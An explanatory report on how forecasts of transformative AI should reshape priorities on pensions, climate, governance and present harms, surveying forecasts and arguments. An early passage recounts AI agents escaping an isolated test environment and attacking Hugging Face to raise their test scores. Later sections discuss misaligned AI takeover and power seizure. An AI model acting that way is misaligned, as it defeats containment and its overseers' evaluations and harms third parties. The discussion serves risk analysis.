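# Preparing before the Singularity: how the expected date of advanced AI changes the priority of debt, climate change, governance and present harms

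## What is meant by the Singularity, timelines and near-term problems

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Some researchers now expect AI to transform the world within years or a few decades. Whether someone who expects this in about ten years should still work on pensions, emissions or treaties depends on how probable the different dates are and on the kind of problem. Pension shortfalls and the damage from greenhouse gases build up over decades, so advanced AI might come in time to help with both. A treaty on AI may be worth having only if governments sign it before the AI exists.

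### Origin of the idea and basic terms

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) made the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) gave this event its lasting name in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. John von Neumann had already spoken of a coming "singularity" in human history, but Vinge read him as meaning ordinary progress getting ever faster. Vinge considered the essential feature to be the creation of minds greater than human ones, whether through AI, computer networks, links between people and computers, or biology. Ray Kurzweil became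 the idea's most visible advocate with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to the summary in Resilience's *Singularity > Climate Change > Peak Oil > Financial Crisis* (2010), Kurzweil calculated that by the mid-2040s the computers built each year would have a billion times the processing capacity of all humanity, and he thought the outcome would be good for people.

Predicted dates have been part of the idea from the start, and their record is mixed. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that ends in about four years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a more explicit method that Kurzweil helped pioneer, which is to estimate the computation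 needed to match the human brain and predict human-level AI for when that much is available.

The Singularity is hard to plan around because, by definition, nobody can see past it. Most people who plan for advanced AI use a lower bar, transformative AI, which means AI capable enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this bar because plans that mature after it is reached are likely to be heavily disrupted. Below, "arrival" means the time when transformative AI begins to change the world.

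Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. People now use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" to mean a period of very rapid progress that begins when AI does the work of improving AI. This could happen well before any machine beats every human at everything. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers meant it to pursue. Any hope of handing today's problems to advanced AI depends on alignment. Good himself wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

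### Three meanings of "near-term problem"

"Near-term problem" can mean harm that AI does now, present suffering unrelated to AI, or an existing problem that will do most of its harm later. The date when advanced AI arrives affects these three very differently.

*Is This the Singularity?*, from Telling the Future, recounts a harm that AI has already caused. In 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a supposedly isolated test environment without anyone noticing. They then coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI, to try to get better test scores. Such failures are more urgent if transformative AI is two years away than if it is thirty, because developers have less time to practise containing weaker agents before they build far more capable ones.

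This report uses "present harm" for anything that people suffer now, whether or not AI causes it. For example, a child who falls ill with malaria this month suffers a present harm that AI did not cause. Treatment succeeds or fails within weeks, before even the earliest date that any serious forecaster gives for the Singularity. That date makes almost no difference to the illness, though it may matter a great deal for the child's later life.

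A slow-moving problem is one whose main harms fall over decades, such as public debt or climate change. Suppose a pension fund can pay in full until 2045 and will fall short after that. If advanced AI arrives in 2030, a richer economy or better tools might close the gap in the fifteen years before payments fall short. If it arrives in 2055, pensioners will already have gone short for ten years. The trustees might be tempted by deferral, which means leaving a problem for people to solve with the help of advanced AI after it arrives. Whether deferral is sensible or reckless depends almost entirely on when advanced AI arrives and what it can do about the problem.

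The idea of leaving climate change for advanced AI to solve has only recently become plausible. The 2010 post on Resilience listed four threats in order of when their main impact would come: the financial crisis, the peak in world oil supply, climate change and the Singularity. It placed the worst effects of climate change in the second half of this century, and some kind of singularity later than Kurzweil predicted. If that order is right, there is no point in waiting for advanced AI to deal with the climate, because the damage comes first. Several of the forecasts below reverse the order of climate change and AI, with transformative AI arriving decades before the worst of the warming.

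The treaty differs from the earlier cases because the harm it should prevent lies in the future and may come soon. Its value depends on the window, the limited period in which an action is possible or effective. Governments might be able to agree on limits for AI development only while no country has a decisive lead. An earlier arrival shortens the window, which can make work on the treaty more valuable, because there is less time for anyone else to do it, or less valuable, because it may not be finished in time. People who compare such cases use the term "leverage" for how much good a given effort does if arrival falls at a particular date.

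### When forecasters expect arrival

A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to possible arrival dates for advanced AI. "Ten years" usually means the median, the date by which they think arrival is 50% likely, which doesn't show how widely the probabilities are spread. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought reports that 2028 was the most likely year in his forecast, yet he gave only a 27% chance of reaching the threshold by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates more than 25 years away. Ord argues that because experts continue to disagree, distributions should be at least this wide.

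Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved sharply towards earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached roughly when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. An earlier update from the AI Futures Project, in August, dealt mainly with a lower milestone, the Automated Coder. A company with one would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than do without AI for coding.

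The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts as well as forecasters with strong records, obtained a much later date in its survey of 20 April to 11 May. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether such predictions can be graded, reports the results. The survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, which the institute defined more precisely for its question.

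| Source | Date of forecast | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Brendan Halstead's figures) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Forethought (Ord's figures) | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
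| Lee, on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

Like the AI Futures group, users of the forecasting site Metaculus have moved their AGI forecasts earlier, though over a longer period. A chart by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reproduced by Forethought, shows their average forecast falling from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. The site's community forecast still covers a very wide range of dates.

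The middle of these medians would not be a meaningful estimate, because the forecasts are about different events. A Superhuman AI Researcher would appear inside one company and might at first leave the rest of the economy much as before, whereas Ord's threshold refers partly to effects on the world. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists other events that people have in mind when they discuss timelines, including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The AI Futures group assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down, and the institute's 2050 applies only to futures in which AGI comes before 2100. Some predictions give no threshold to compare. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

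Definitions do not explain the whole gap, however. On ability alone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a harder test than the institute's, yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds of arriving two decades before the institute's median. The institute's cost limit makes its own test somewhat harder, but that seems unlikely to account for twenty years. Most of the difference must come from disagreement about the pace of progress. Some may also come from timing, since the panel answered six months before the evidence that changed the AI Futures group's forecast.

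That evidence was a 5 November report by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The group extrapolated from the speed-up in several ways, and most of the resulting dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher fell between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

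There are good reasons to be cautious about the 2027 date. These extrapolations rely heavily on one report about one company, and Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence as proprietary. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their conclusions. thezvi agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. He also argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October.

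The forecasters' own estimates have also moved, first later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. In April 2026 the group moved its medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the November revision went further in the same direction. These medians can move by several years in far less time than it takes to reform a pension system or plan and build a power grid. Anyone choosing such work has to consider how it would fare across the whole range of dates, including the late ones.

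People who take these forecasts seriously have drawn three conclusions about what to work on. Some would give slow-moving problems less weight because they expect advanced AI to solve them or make them irrelevant before their worst effects arrive. Some would use the remaining time to prepare for its arrival, prioritizing work that will be impossible afterwards. Others would work on present problems regardless of when advanced AI arrives.

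## The case for giving slow-moving problems less weight

The political writer Kevin Drum made this case in a 2013 post for Mother Jones. He was responding to the journalist Ezra Klein, who had described an implant that monitors the bloodstream and alerts paramedics when the patient is about to have a heart attack. Klein thought such devices could change medicine so much that he had little confidence in forecasts of health spending 30, 50 or 75 years ahead. Drum had the same doubt about nearly every long-term problem.

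### Drum's argument and his reasons for worrying anyway

Drum believed that true AI was only a few decades away. He reasoned that if AI is everywhere by about 2040, nearly every long-term problem will either go away or change in ways nobody can imagine. His examples included medical inflation (the rising cost of healthcare), falling employment, the financing of Social Security (the US public pension programme) and global warming. He thought it was still worth worrying about how to adapt the economy fairly to a world with AI, and about any important threat that AI might not affect much, such as global thermonuclear war. He called everything else "just noise", though a footnote hinted that readers shouldn't take the post too seriously.

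The post doesn't explain how AI would make these problems disappear. Drum was more specific about the climate in a magazine article quoted in the LessWrong post *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology*. He imagines computers that are smarter than people by 2040 and work out how to generate limitless green energy, while robots build the infrastructure to deliver it. On pensions, the Slow Boring article *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* argues that supporting retired people becomes much easier if the economy needs less human labour. It also warns that AI's effects on jobs will destabilise the tax base, so the money might not reach pensioners without new taxes.

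Drum admitted that he still worried about healthcare costs and the stability of banks. His best explanation is that people should keep working on these problems as insurance in case AI doesn't work out. For the pension fund that can pay in full only until 2045, suppose there is a 70% chance that transformative AI arrives before then, and a 60% chance that it closes the gap if it does. The chance that AI rescues the fund in time is then 42%, so a repair made today keeps 58% of the value it would have in a world without AI. On those numbers, the trustees can reasonably give the shortfall less weight than they used to, but they would be reckless to ignore it.

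Drum also mentioned empathy for people who will suffer in the next few years, even if their troubles make no difference in the end. This is a good reason to work on the part of a problem that hurts people now. Someone who can't afford an operation this year gains nothing from AI in 2040. But this empathy gives no reason to worry about what Social Security will owe in 2060, so it justifies only some of the work Drum wanted to defend.

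In the end Drum suspected that much of his worry was habit, which doesn't justify it. A better reason is that a writer who has spent years on health policy can probably do more good there than in AI research, and Drum said he couldn't do much about AI. That is only a partial excuse, because his own argument still counted nuclear war and the fairness of an AI economy as worth worrying about, and a political writer can contribute to both.

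### The premises behind the argument

An early arrival date is only part of what Drum's conclusion needs. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Most of the problem's costs fall after arrival.
2. Advanced AI can remove those costs, and people will use it to do so.
3. What AI does later will swamp what people do now, so early effort hardly changes the outcome.
4. Neglecting the problem until arrival does no lasting damage.

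All four conditions have to hold. If AI will eventually cure a disease but work today would bring the cure forward by several years, the work is worth doing. Similarly, even if AI would contribute far more to conservation than today's research, neglecting that research is a mistake if a species dies out in the meantime.

The case for giving slow-moving problems less weight assumes that advanced AI will arrive before they cause harm. The insurance argument against this is that if AI arrives late, the harm will come first. The argument from empathy is that nearly every slow-moving problem is already causing some harm.

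The premise that AI will remove the costs is weakest where a solution depends on processes slower than thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Staniford gave two reasons for doubt in a 2010 post on Resilience. New medical technologies need large clinical trials to show that they are safe, whereas new chips don't, so he expected machine intelligence to progress much faster than medicine. After a decade in technology start-ups, he had also concluded that customers adopt a technology because they profit from it or enjoy it, regardless of its effect on human welfare. By that reasoning, advanced AI might make a clean power grid technically easy years before anyone finds it profitable to build one.

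Some people think AI will remove an entire problem as a side effect. In the comments under Häberli's forum post *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025), Will Aldred quotes another user, RobertM, who makes this claim about farm animals. RobertM argues that if people build transformative AI and solve alignment, cultured meat will be so much cheaper and better than meat from animals that no meaningful agricultural industry will remain. A few people might still want to farm animals, but they could prevent suffering at trivial cost. Most of today's campaigns for better farm conditions would become irrelevant once such AI arrived. RobertM allows for one large exception, in which AI locks in values that people would reject on reflection and that cause huge numbers of animals to suffer. Preventing that would matter more than almost anything else an animal campaigner could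 do.

### How later work swamps earlier work

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the clearest example of swamping, although they generally argue that people should prepare now for many of the problems AI will bring. They concede that if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, spending more on searching for drug candidates by hand has limited benefit. The extra spending makes a real difference only until drug-discovery AI arrives, after which AI's discoveries swamp the earlier ones.

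Drum's magazine article illustrates why this might happen with the task of refilling an empty Lake Michigan. You add one fluid ounce of water in 1940, then every 18 months you add twice as much as the time before. By 2010 there are a few inches of water here and there. By 2025 the lake is full. Drum used the lake to explain the growth of computing power, but the arithmetic applies to any effort that doubles at a steady rate. There are ten doublings between 2010 and 2025, so the water added in the first seventy years is only about a thousandth of the lake.

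Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if current trends continue until AI contributes as much research effort as people do, AI's contribution would then grow at least 25-fold a year. If it grew smoothly at that rate for two years, AI would contribute as much research effort in the second year as today's human researchers would in more than 180 years. But discoveries may not increase as fast as effort does. The growth in effort may not last either, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on power and chip production to slow it.

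The lake example is also simpler than research in an important way, because the water doubles whether or not anyone poured in the earlier ounces. Researchers, human or artificial, build on earlier results, so skipping the early work may slow everything that follows.

Even in drug discovery, AI may not completely swamp earlier work, because new candidates still have to go through trials. Suppose chemists find a candidate in 2026 that needs eight years of trials, and AI that can immediately find an equally good one arrives in 2031. If trials still take eight years, the chemists' drug reaches patients in 2034 and the AI's drug in 2039, so the earlier discovery gives patients five extra years of treatment. If AI also makes trials four times as fast from 2031, the gain falls to little more than a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse list drug development among the fields where slow and expensive experiments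 will hold progress back. Swamping therefore depends on whether AI speeds up every stage of the work or only the thinking.

The drug example satisfies the premise about lasting damage quite well. Patients who die before a drug is available are a terrible loss, but the delay doesn't make the drug harder to find later. Climate change is different because greenhouse gases accumulate, and both the climate and the economy's infrastructure take decades to respond. Staniford argues that by the time everyone agrees the problem is urgent, a great deal of damage is already unavoidable. He includes species extinctions in that damage, and abundant energy later would not by itself reverse them.

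### The aligned-or-misaligned dilemma

A more radical argument reaches a similar conclusion without Drum's assumption that AI will turn out well. MacAskill and Moorhouse present it as a reply a sceptic might make to their call for preparation. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and the other problems will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve them. Either way, the sceptic would conclude, people need to prepare now only for alignment and should leave the other problems until aligned superintelligence exists.

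This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on how likely alignment is. An optimist who expects superintelligence to fix the climate and a pessimist who expects it to kill everyone can agree that emissions don't deserve much attention today. The sceptic applies the argument to problems that would arise only after superintelligence, where it has some force. When people extend it to pensions or global warming, it leaves even less to worry about than Drum did, because he kept nuclear war on his list and the argument seems to remove it.

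The dilemma covers only what happens after superintelligence arrives, so it relies on the premise about timing just as much as Drum's argument does. A nuclear war, for example, could happen before anyone builds superintelligence, and then neither half of the dilemma would apply. The same is true of every other harm that occurs before then, and of a future in which superintelligence takes a century to arrive.

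The aligned half of the dilemma has another weakness. Developers might build an aligned system to win a market or a war. Someone with authority over it still has to decide that it should help pensioners, and other people have to carry out its recommendations. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main reply to the sceptic is that some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and some chances to deal with problems will be gone by then. If they are right, the dilemma fails even for people who are confident superintelligence is close.

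### Staniford's ranking

Three years before Drum's post, Staniford had ordered the same kinds of problem very differently. He listed four threats: the financial crisis, the peak in oil supply, climate change and the Singularity. He thought each one was both later and more dangerous than the one before.

He ranked the financial crisis as the least serious because debt is not a physical quantity. People had made more promises than they could keep and would have to renegotiate them. That would hurt, but countries had defaulted for centuries and civilisation had survived. An oil shortage is a physical limit, and coping with it means rebuilding transport and other infrastructure over a few decades. But high prices force everyone to notice the shortage and use less oil. Nobody pays an immediate price for emitting greenhouse gases, so he ranked climate change as a greater danger than an oil shortage.

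Even so, Staniford thought Western societies knew how to approach a problem like climate change. Wind, solar and nuclear power already existed, and engineers enjoy improving them. He was more afraid of the Singularity because innovation would cause the trouble. A machine as intelligent as a worker can work through the night, has no human rights and can be copied as often as its owner likes. He expected the share of people in work to fall to zero if machines reached that level. His evidence for this was thin, though. His data showed that the share of men aged 25 to 54 in work had fallen slowly over several decades, and he doubted that it would reach zero by Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

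Drum and Staniford therefore draw opposite lessons from a problem's distance in the future. Drum thinks a distant problem deserves less worry because AI will probably arrive before it does. Staniford thought the most distant threat was also the worst, and that people needed to identify it early because solutions to the smaller problems might not be radical enough for it. He even thought that solving the smaller problems could make matters worse, because dealing with debt, oil and climate through ever more innovation would probably bring forward the day when the economy no longer needs people.

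Drum and Staniford are closer on jobs than this suggests. Drum listed falling employment among the problems that AI would end or transform, but he also said that adapting the economy fairly was one of the few things still worth worrying about. He would therefore have had reason to share at least some of Staniford's concern.

Staniford's ranking relied on the later problems also being the more serious ones. If transformative AI arrives in the 2030s, the Singularity may come before the worst of climate change and still be more serious, which would strengthen his case for attending to it first. His point about debt doesn't depend on dates. If governments can renegotiate what they owe without permanent loss to society, that is a reason to give debt less weight even if AI never arrives.

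### What changes within a field

Someone who accepts part of this argument can still work on climate policy or public health rather than switch to AI. In January 2025 Häberli complained that effective altruists had split into people who worked on AI safety and people who worked on everything else as though transformative AI were not coming. He suggested that everyone should assume AI was likely to reshape the world within 10 to 15 years, and then ask what to work on in their own field.

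A commenter who signs as Denkenberger gave the most detailed answer. The general advice is to move from work that pays off slowly to work that pays off soon:

| Field | Less emphasis | More emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Cutting emissions | Adaptation, and disasters that could happen within about twenty years |
| Nuclear weapons | Major reductions in arsenals | Preventing war, especially one that AI-enabled systems or AI-related tensions might cause, and helping people survive one |
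| Pandemics | Wide use of germicidal ultraviolet light and better air filtration | Early warning, rapid protection after an outbreak, and stopping AI from helping to cause one |

The climate disasters Denkenberger has in mind include extreme weather on several continents at once and the collapse of the subpolar gyre, a large system of rotating ocean currents. Denkenberger would also do less field-building (training people and creating organisations that may become useful many years later). An arms treaty that takes twenty years to negotiate and carry out can't prevent a war in the tenth year, whereas a better procedure for handling a false alarm might.

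This advice doesn't make nuclear war or pandemics less important overall. Denkenberger expects AI to make nuclear conflict and engineered pandemics more likely, which may offset the loss of the slower projects. Drum thought AI might leave the risk of nuclear war more or less unchanged, so Denkenberger gives a stronger reason to keep working on it.

Quick payoffs matter less if advanced AI is likely to arrive late. Patrick Hoang, a student who replied to Häberli, gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do AI research on its own by 2040, and a 50% chance by 2060. He thought it "silly to cut out everything that happens after 2040". On his odds, a project that matures in 2045 has a better than even chance of finishing before such AI exists. Some projects would remain worthwhile even with a hard ten-year limit. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, estimated that a charity promoting the electrical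 stunning of shrimp would keep half of its cost-effectiveness if the world were certain to end in ten years, which would still leave it far more cost-effective than the alternatives he considered.

A more recent version of the argument favours grants that AI would make more valuable, even if they are slow. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, puts the chance of transformative AI within one to six years at 50% or more. Conrad funds work on alternatives to conventional meat, and advises other grantmakers to consider which obstacle would remain if science suddenly became much faster. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, regulators might become the main obstacle. A grant for policy advocacy then looks better, even though the advocacy may take years and have most of its effect after transformative AI arrives. Extra laboratory research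 would matter little because AI would do the same work, but a favourable law would become more valuable because AI would produce more for it to permit.

Conrad compares AI with the US election of 2024. Donors to global health could see that Donald Trump had roughly a 50% chance of winning, yet most hadn't prepared for what his government might do, and they weren't ready when it dismantled the US aid agency USAID. The comparison supports preparing for an event that is merely likely, though a change of government is much easier to picture than a world with transformative AI.

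One reader, Dicentra, found it strange that grantmakers could expect advanced AI so soon and not consider leaving their fields to work on it. Conrad agreed that more of them should consider it, but said many are most useful in the field they already know. Conrad also conceded that adjusting their grants while staying in that field might still be a form of denial.

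## The case for preparing before advanced AI arrives

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their reply to the aligned-or-misaligned dilemma with the idea that research would speed up much more than people would. They imagine the discoveries and political events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline for deciding would have led to a very different and far riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI able to replace human researchers would probably cause a speed-up of about this size. AI advisers might help leaders keep up, but leaders would still have to understand the advice, and parliaments and courts would still have to follow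 their timetables.

### Problems that arrive before the help

Suppose AI can help a small group seize control of a country before it can help everyone else stop them. If the group succeeds, nobody else can later use a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group will control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because a takeover is easier when the AI has willing human partners who are already powerful. They also think AI may be able to disrupt public debate, for example by producing persuasive falsehoods for anyone who wants them, before governments can use AI to manage the disruption.

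In some cases the best preparation is to postpone the problem. Whoever first sends probes to other stars might be able to control those stars permanently, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send such probes, at least for a time or without wide approval. People could then use superintelligence to work out how to govern space settlement before it begins, but someone would have to secure the delay in advance.

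### Precedents, treaties and terms of office

The chance to influence a problem may come before the problem itself. Governments are currently setting norms and laws for autonomous weapons, which could affect how large their drone armies later become. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a new one could easily still be in force during an intelligence explosion. This is a good reason to hurry only if early rules usually last, which has to be judged from the record of actual rules and treaties.

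Other work has to start early because it is slow. Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. Even in an emergency, officials follow procedures that have little to do with the difficulty of the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on its emergency approval almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

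Replacing leaders also takes time. If an intelligence explosion begins in 2031, the US president who has to deal with it will most likely be the one elected in 2028. Boards can take months or years to replace a chief executive. A leader who has never thought about advanced AI may not be able to learn the background while new technologies appear every week. Voters and boards who want responsible leaders during an intelligence explosion therefore have to choose them before it begins.

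### Agreements that depend on not knowing the winner

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a binding agreement between the US and China that whichever country "wins the race" to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both should be willing to sign because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having everything.

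The average outcome is 20% either way, so a government that cared only about averages would be indifferent. The argument relies on diminishing returns. The first fifth of the world's resources might make a country safe and its people rich, while the last fifth would add much less. A concave utility function, which rises more and more slowly as resources increase, captures this. Suppose that a government values its share at the square root of the percentage it controls:

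- A guaranteed 20% is worth √20, or about 4.5.
- A 20% chance of 100%, with nothing otherwise, is worth 0.2 × √100, or 2.

Since the square root of 4 is 2, the gamble is worth the same to the weaker rival as a guaranteed 4%, and it should accept any guarantee above that. The stronger rival has an 80% chance of winning, so its gamble is worth 0.8 × √100, or 8, the same as a guaranteed 64%. Any deal that gives the weaker rival between 4% and 36% is therefore better for both than the race.

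*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, gives a more extreme example. Two powers each have an even chance of winning control of 10,000 units of resources, and the loser keeps 1. If every tenfold increase in resources matters equally to them (a logarithmic utility function), the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each of them 5,000.

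The room for a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead, and disappears once the race is over. With the square-root function, if the weaker rival's chance of winning falls from 20% to 1%, the stronger one will insist on at least 98% of the total, which leaves less than 2% to bargain over.

Both examples assume that the rivals agree on the odds. If each government thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand a share of at least 64%, and no division can satisfy them both. Some rulers may also be less averse to risk than the examples suggest. A ruler who thinks that sharing the world with a hostile system is almost as bad as losing to it will prefer to race.

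Even if both sides sincerely want the deal, it may fail because the winner has to hand over resources after the race, when the loser can no longer punish a refusal. Governments keep many of today's treaties partly because they fear sanctions or a bad reputation, but neither would matter much to a country that could dominate all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, though they hope that AI could help.

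One remedy in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* is to prevent either side from ever winning outright. The two powers would grow in proportion and monitor each other, so that each could retaliate against a small breach before it became a large one. The US and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear weapons. They used satellites and inspections to check each other's arsenals, and limited their missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. The method fails if one side can gain a decisive lead in secret or in a single step, and a fast intelligence explosion might make either possible. Governments could also build AI systems to enforce the agreement even against the governments' own interests, but they would have had little time to test those systems. A modest deal that covers only certain resources or expires after a fixed period might work better.

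Kokotajlo's group has proposed a different kind of agreement in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo discusses in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the scenario, the US and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Each country would have to comply while the other could still respond to a violation, so the deal seems easier to enforce than a promise to share the winnings afterwards. But the two countries would still have to agree before either felt sure of winning.

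Agreements within a country have a better chance because courts and police already exist to enforce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the US might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could use AI to take control, those people will have more reason to resist restrictions and more power to block them.

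### When, how and for whom AI help is available

People can also prepare by making advanced AI more useful when it comes. Collecting good data on a problem, or working out exactly which questions need answers, may let developers train AI for that problem sooner. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* applies this to large questions of strategy, such as how to design institutions for digital beings. Few people reason well about such questions, and there are rarely known correct answers to train AI on, so Forethought wants experts to start writing examples and tests now. It thinks getting competent AI help even three to six months earlier could matter a great deal. If technology were advancing at ten times its usual rate, six months would bring five years of ordinary progress.

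Decision-makers also have to be able to use AI's help. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing and privacy rules, and staff can practise with weaker systems. Getting leaders to listen may be harder, because many politicians already choose advisers for their loyalty and might ignore an AI that tells them something unwelcome.

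Developers could make this worse by building AI that flatters its users. Some AI companies publish a model specification, which sets out how their AI should behave, and early choices about its contents could carry over to superintelligent advisers. For example, a company might tell its AI to obey both the US Constitution and the president. It then has to decide what the AI should do if the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, and how sure the AI must be before it refuses. It would be better to settle this before such an order comes.

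Finally, it matters who has access to AI help. If only the leaders of AI companies or a few officials have superintelligent advisers, everyone else will struggle to hold those leaders and officials to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access, with exceptions for dangerous knowledge such as how to design a biological weapon.

Preparing early should appeal even to people who plan to leave slow-moving problems for advanced AI, because that plan fails if governments can't or won't use the AI.

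### Ord on early and late work

Even when a problem can't wait, some kinds of work on it are better done late. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord discussed five considerations that affect the best time to work on risks of human extinction or similarly permanent catastrophes.

| Consideration | How it affects the value of work | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | People see distant threats less clearly, so early work may address the wrong risk or use the wrong approach | Late work |
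| Course setting | If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more effort | Early work |
| Self-improvement | People and organisations have longer to use skills or influence that they gain early | Early work |
| Growth | Early investment or recruitment can multiply the money and labour available later | Early work |
| Serial depth | Some projects have stages that must follow one another, so extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start | Early work |

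Ord concluded that people should begin with course setting (finding a better direction), self-improvement and growth, and do more of the research on specific risks later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. An hour spent on course setting or growth might be worth ten times as much as usual, and he thought an early hour of recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of work later. These are rough guesses, and Ord called for quantitative models. He was least certain about serial depth, the need to do some work in sequence, as with the floors of a skyscraper. He didn't know how many years ahead research needs to start, and the examples he knew from business covered only a couple of years.

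Ord's 2014 advice also assumed there was plenty of time. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040; the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years for early investments to produce results. At a real return of 3% a year, money doubles in about 23 years but grows by only 16% in five. A student who trains for four years has only one year to contribute if transformative AI arrives in five. Anyone who now expects an early arrival should therefore put more into direct work than Ord recommended, and less into growth.

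It is hard to tell whether Ord's advice was right for its own decade. The Effective Altruism Forum hosts an older copy of the essay from the Global Priorities Project. After 12 years, an editor there brought it back to readers' attention and asked whether the movement should have put more into funding, influence and general expertise. One reader answered that the movement still lacks the talent and power needed for big problems, and that it had repeatedly taken people and resources away from efforts that were growing well. That answer is consistent with Ord's view, but it is only one person's impression.

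### The risk of preparing for the wrong thing

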